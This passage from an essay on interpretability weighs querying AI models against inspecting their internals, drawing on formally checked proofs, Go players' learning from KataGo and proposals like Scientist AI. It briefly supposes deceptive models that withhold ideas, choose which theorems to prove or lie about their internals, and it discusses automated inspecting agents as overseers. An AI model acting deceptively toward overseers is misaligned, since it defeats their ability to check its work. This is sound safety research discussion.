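Querying has become much more competitive with inspection since Olah and Hubinger made these arguments. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, which for a 2 × 2 table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$ are $ad-bc$ and $ad+bc$.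 The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, this is impossible for the permanent.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whoever wrote it. A deceptive model could withhold a useful idea or choose which theorems to prove, but it could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof.

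This removes much of the safety argument for inspecting a model to learn mathematics, and inspection isn't obviously faster either. Davies and colleagues used attribution in 2021 to find a formula related to the combinatorial invariance conjecture, and five years later a queried model proved the conjecture. The comparison is unfair because the 2021 network was built only to predict coefficients, but a mathematician choosing a method today would have to consider it.

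Querying can produce results that people understand. Aaronson also describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its three human authors credit an OpenAI model with the main ideas and say they verified, simplified and clarified them.

Most questions outside mathematics have no such checker. Checking whether a blood test detects Alzheimer's takes hundreds of patients, and checking whether a drug is safe can take years. Nobody can test advice about a one-off decision in advance. Inspection could help people judge an answer by showing what it depends on, as when Goodfire traced a diagnosis to fragment length. However, that explanation needs confirmation from the same patients and trials as the answer, so inspection can help people decide which answers to test first but can't replace the tests.

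### Models without words

Inspection has a better chance with specialised models that can't answer questions. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Meteorologists can't ask it in words why a storm will turn north, so if it has learned something about storms that they have missed, they will have to work it out for themselves.

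They could still learn a good deal from the outputs. A researcher could change the winds in one region of the input at a time and see how the forecast changes. That would be querying without words. Inspection becomes more attractive when there are too many possible changes to try. Forecasters also don't need an explanation before they use a forecast. They find out within days whether it was right, and a long record of accuracy is a good reason to trust the next one, at least for similar storms.

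Carter, in *The Legibility Problem*, argues that this kind of trust will not be enough for science. Discoveries have to pass through laboratories, hospitals and regulators, so one that nobody can interpret may never get used. He concedes that this is a matter of degree, since millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. He proposes building systems to explain AI discoveries rather than make them. Such systems could work from a model's outputs, its internals or both, so the problem he describes isn't by itself a reason to inspect internals.

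### What Go players learned

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that Go players learn from superhuman programs by studying how the programs play, not by interpreting their weights. There is now good evidence that Go players can learn this way.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo, a superhuman program, choose its own move. They then scored the professional's move as

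$$\text{quality}=100-(w_{\text{AI}}-w_{\text{human}})$$

where each $w$ is the chance of winning, in per cent, that KataGo gives after that move. If KataGo's choice leads to a 52% chance and the professional's to 49%, the professional scores 97.

Move quality changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also looked at the move in each game that first departed from every earlier game on record. These novel moves scored 0.61 points below other moves before the rise and 0.09 points below afterwards, because they improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 per move would add up to roughly 18 percentage points of winning chance against an opponent who had not improved.

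The players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

A change over time could have other causes, but an earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), included a comparison group. It used 1.3 million moves from matches between Korean professionals. Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, which cut some players off from the programs. Players with access improved significantly, while those without it did not. *Computers and chess masters* describes this as evidence that AI caused the gains. However, the players without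 access were probably few, so a modest improvement among them could have gone undetected.

The 2021 study also found that seeing AlphaGo's moves had barely helped players. The large improvement came after October 2017, with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that displays the moves it is considering, the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it expects. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions. They may be right, but the improvement could also have come from players being able to query Leela Zero about any position, whereas AlphaGo's makers had published only selected games. In either case, players learned from the program's output, and nobody had to examine the network's activations.

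Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern. *Computers and chess masters* reports that their study put the improvement at about two percentage points per move within two years. Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, adds that the study covered nearly 750,000 moves and that younger players improved more than older ones.

Querying has taught people only part of what Go programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. At that gap, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Perhaps inspection could teach players some of the rest, but no study has shown that it would.

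In his broader argument against microscope AI, Segerie divides knowledge into three kinds. If a fact is already written down, people can look it up. If finding it takes experiments, they need an agent. If it is hidden in the training data, a model might absorb it, but he thought it would be too hard for people to read from the weights. The last claim is too strong, since the knot theorem and the dark-matter formula both began with patterns that networks had found in data. He also assumes that the AI has to run the experiments, but people can run them after reading a model. Segerie has since become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders.

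### Proposals between asking and inspecting

Several researchers have looked for a method with the convenience of asking and some of the safety of inspection. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model teach through a long conversation, inferring what the student knows and choosing explanations to suit. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero would infer that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. It would then coin a name for the missing concept, set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answer questions about them.

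This could solve the translation problem that left AlphaZero's concepts without a usable description. But a good tutor has to predict how its words will affect the student, and Byrnes's argument that microscopes are safe depended on the model making no such predictions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive. The approach is also hard to evaluate with controlled comparisons, because the student's replies are part of the method and make every lesson different.

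A safer variant, so far only a proposal, is to change the model's internals during the conversation and ask it to explain what changed. This would at least give researchers two sources of evidence to compare, the model's explanation and their own observations of its internals. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with those observations.

Thane Ruthenis would avoid the translation problem by making the knowledge readable from the start. In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes a standalone world-model, a description of how the world works with no agent attached. People would read it much as they learn a huge computer program or new physics from a textbook. The plan is to search for the shortest description of a large body of data, which standard theory expresses as

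$$\min_M\;\big[\ell(M)+\ell(D\mid M)\big]$$

Here $\ell(M)$ is the length of the world-model $M$, and $\ell(D\mid M)$ is the length of whatever else is needed to reconstruct the data $D$. Measuring length in a language that people can read, such as Python, is the important choice. A neural network with a million 16-bit parameters would add 16 million bits to $\ell(M)$, whereas Newton's law of gravity takes one line. Ruthenis expects a readable model to give the shortest total length because the world is organised in levels, and each level is fairly simple once someone understands the one below.

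Most of the argument depends on that expectation. With enough data, an opaque network can easily save more bits than it takes to describe the network, so the search will return something readable only if a shorter readable description exists and the search can find it. One critic cites Shane Legg's 2006 proof that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis replies that Wikipedia is complex too, but readers can find the page they need without learning the rest. Another critic accepts that such a model would contain a lot of new knowledge, but guesses that insisting on readability would set it back about four generations of GPT models. Ruthenis optimistically estimates that the work will take three to five years, and hasn't yet formalised two of its three main subproblems.

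David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, makes a weaker assumption, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people will be able to understand the science needed for the task, even if AI learns much more than they can absorb. People could then discard what they don't understand and build on the rest. Dalrymple thinks this is likely to work for models of the world but not for strategies. For example, the rules of Go are short, but nobody can understand the best way to play. For strategies, he would have computers prove properties of the whole network, so that nobody has to understand it.

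The earlier cases fit this distinction fairly well. The dark-matter formula left out much of what its network had learned but worked better than the network on unfamiliar halos. AlphaZero's concepts belong to a strategy, and nobody has managed to put them into a usable form. But a cell or an economy may have no simplified description accurate enough to be useful, so the hypothesis could hold for some sciences but not others.

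Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI. It would have no goals of its own and would try to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories $T$ that could explain the data $D$. Another would answer questions by weighing the theories:

$$P(\text{answer})=\sum_T P(\text{answer}\mid T)\,P(T\mid D)$$

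Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.7 gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and its only rival gives it a 20% chance. The system would report a 69% chance, expressing no more confidence than the evidence supports. People could read the theories, as with a microscope, but they would mostly use the system by asking it questions.

Gwern's argument applies here too, because anyone could ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve some goal and have another program carry it out. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this by proposing that Scientist AI also act as a guardrail, blocking an agent's action when the estimated risk of harm is too high. That might make agents safer, but it would not stop people from building them.

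### Agents that do the inspecting

The most direct way to reduce the human labour of inspection is to have AI do it. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* describes several steps towards this. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write descriptions of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. More recent systems called activation oracles answer people's questions about a model's activations. Predictive concept decoders compress the activations into 16 concepts and predict the model's behaviour from those alone, so a person can trace each prediction back to a few concepts.

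Barez wants an agent to manage the whole process. In his main example, a doctor doubts an AI system's diagnosis because the patient belongs to a group for which the usual assumption fails. The agent turns the doubt into a hypothesis about the model's internals, finds the components responsible, compares ways of changing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects. Barez presents this as a research agenda and does not report results. His agent would also modify the model as well as inspect it.

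Agents can reduce the work of inspection. They have already described every feature behind the ESM Atlas, which would take one person months. But people proposed microscope AI to avoid relying on agents, and automating inspection means relying on them again. It also brings back the problem of the diamond in the vault, because an activation oracle is a kind of reporter, and its developers can check its answers only where they have another way of finding the truth.

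An inspecting agent could still be safer than one that acts in the world, because it needs permission only to read activations, run tests on a copy of the model and write reports. It can also be weaker than the model it studies, though the model used to describe GPT-2 was not. But recognising a new principle of biology in a mass of activations may take nearly as much skill as discovering it. If an agent has that skill, people could give it the biology data and ask what it finds. Automated inspection is worth the extra step only when the specialised model has learned something the agent could not easily find in the data. That may be true of ESMC, the protein model behind the Atlas.

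### Does inspection speed up AI development?

Even if inspection became competitive, the same tools could help companies build more powerful AI. According to Segerie, insights from research on induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, led to better architectures. He also cites a method that made language models run faster and is very similar to the logit lens, a tool for reading a model's intermediate layers. Segerie expects such uses to come more easily than safety uses because speed and accuracy are easier to measure than safety. He also thinks automating interpretability, which Olah has suggested may be necessary, could be harmful.

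*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah accepted part of this objection. He agreed that interpretability probably speeds up AI development, but thought the benefit would outweigh the harm. He reasoned that if understanding models lets people design better ones than an automated search can, progress will speed up, but the field will also move towards deliberate design, which he expected to help greatly with safety. If it doesn't, interpretability won't speed up progress much, and people can still use it to check models for problems.

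Segerie's example of faster models is a problem for this reply, because a company can adopt one useful trick without changing how it designs anything else. Development would then speed up without the shift towards understanding that Olah hoped would offset the speedup. The objection is weaker when people inspect a specialised model to learn about its subject. A formula for dark matter doesn't help anyone build a stronger language model, although the tools used to find it might.
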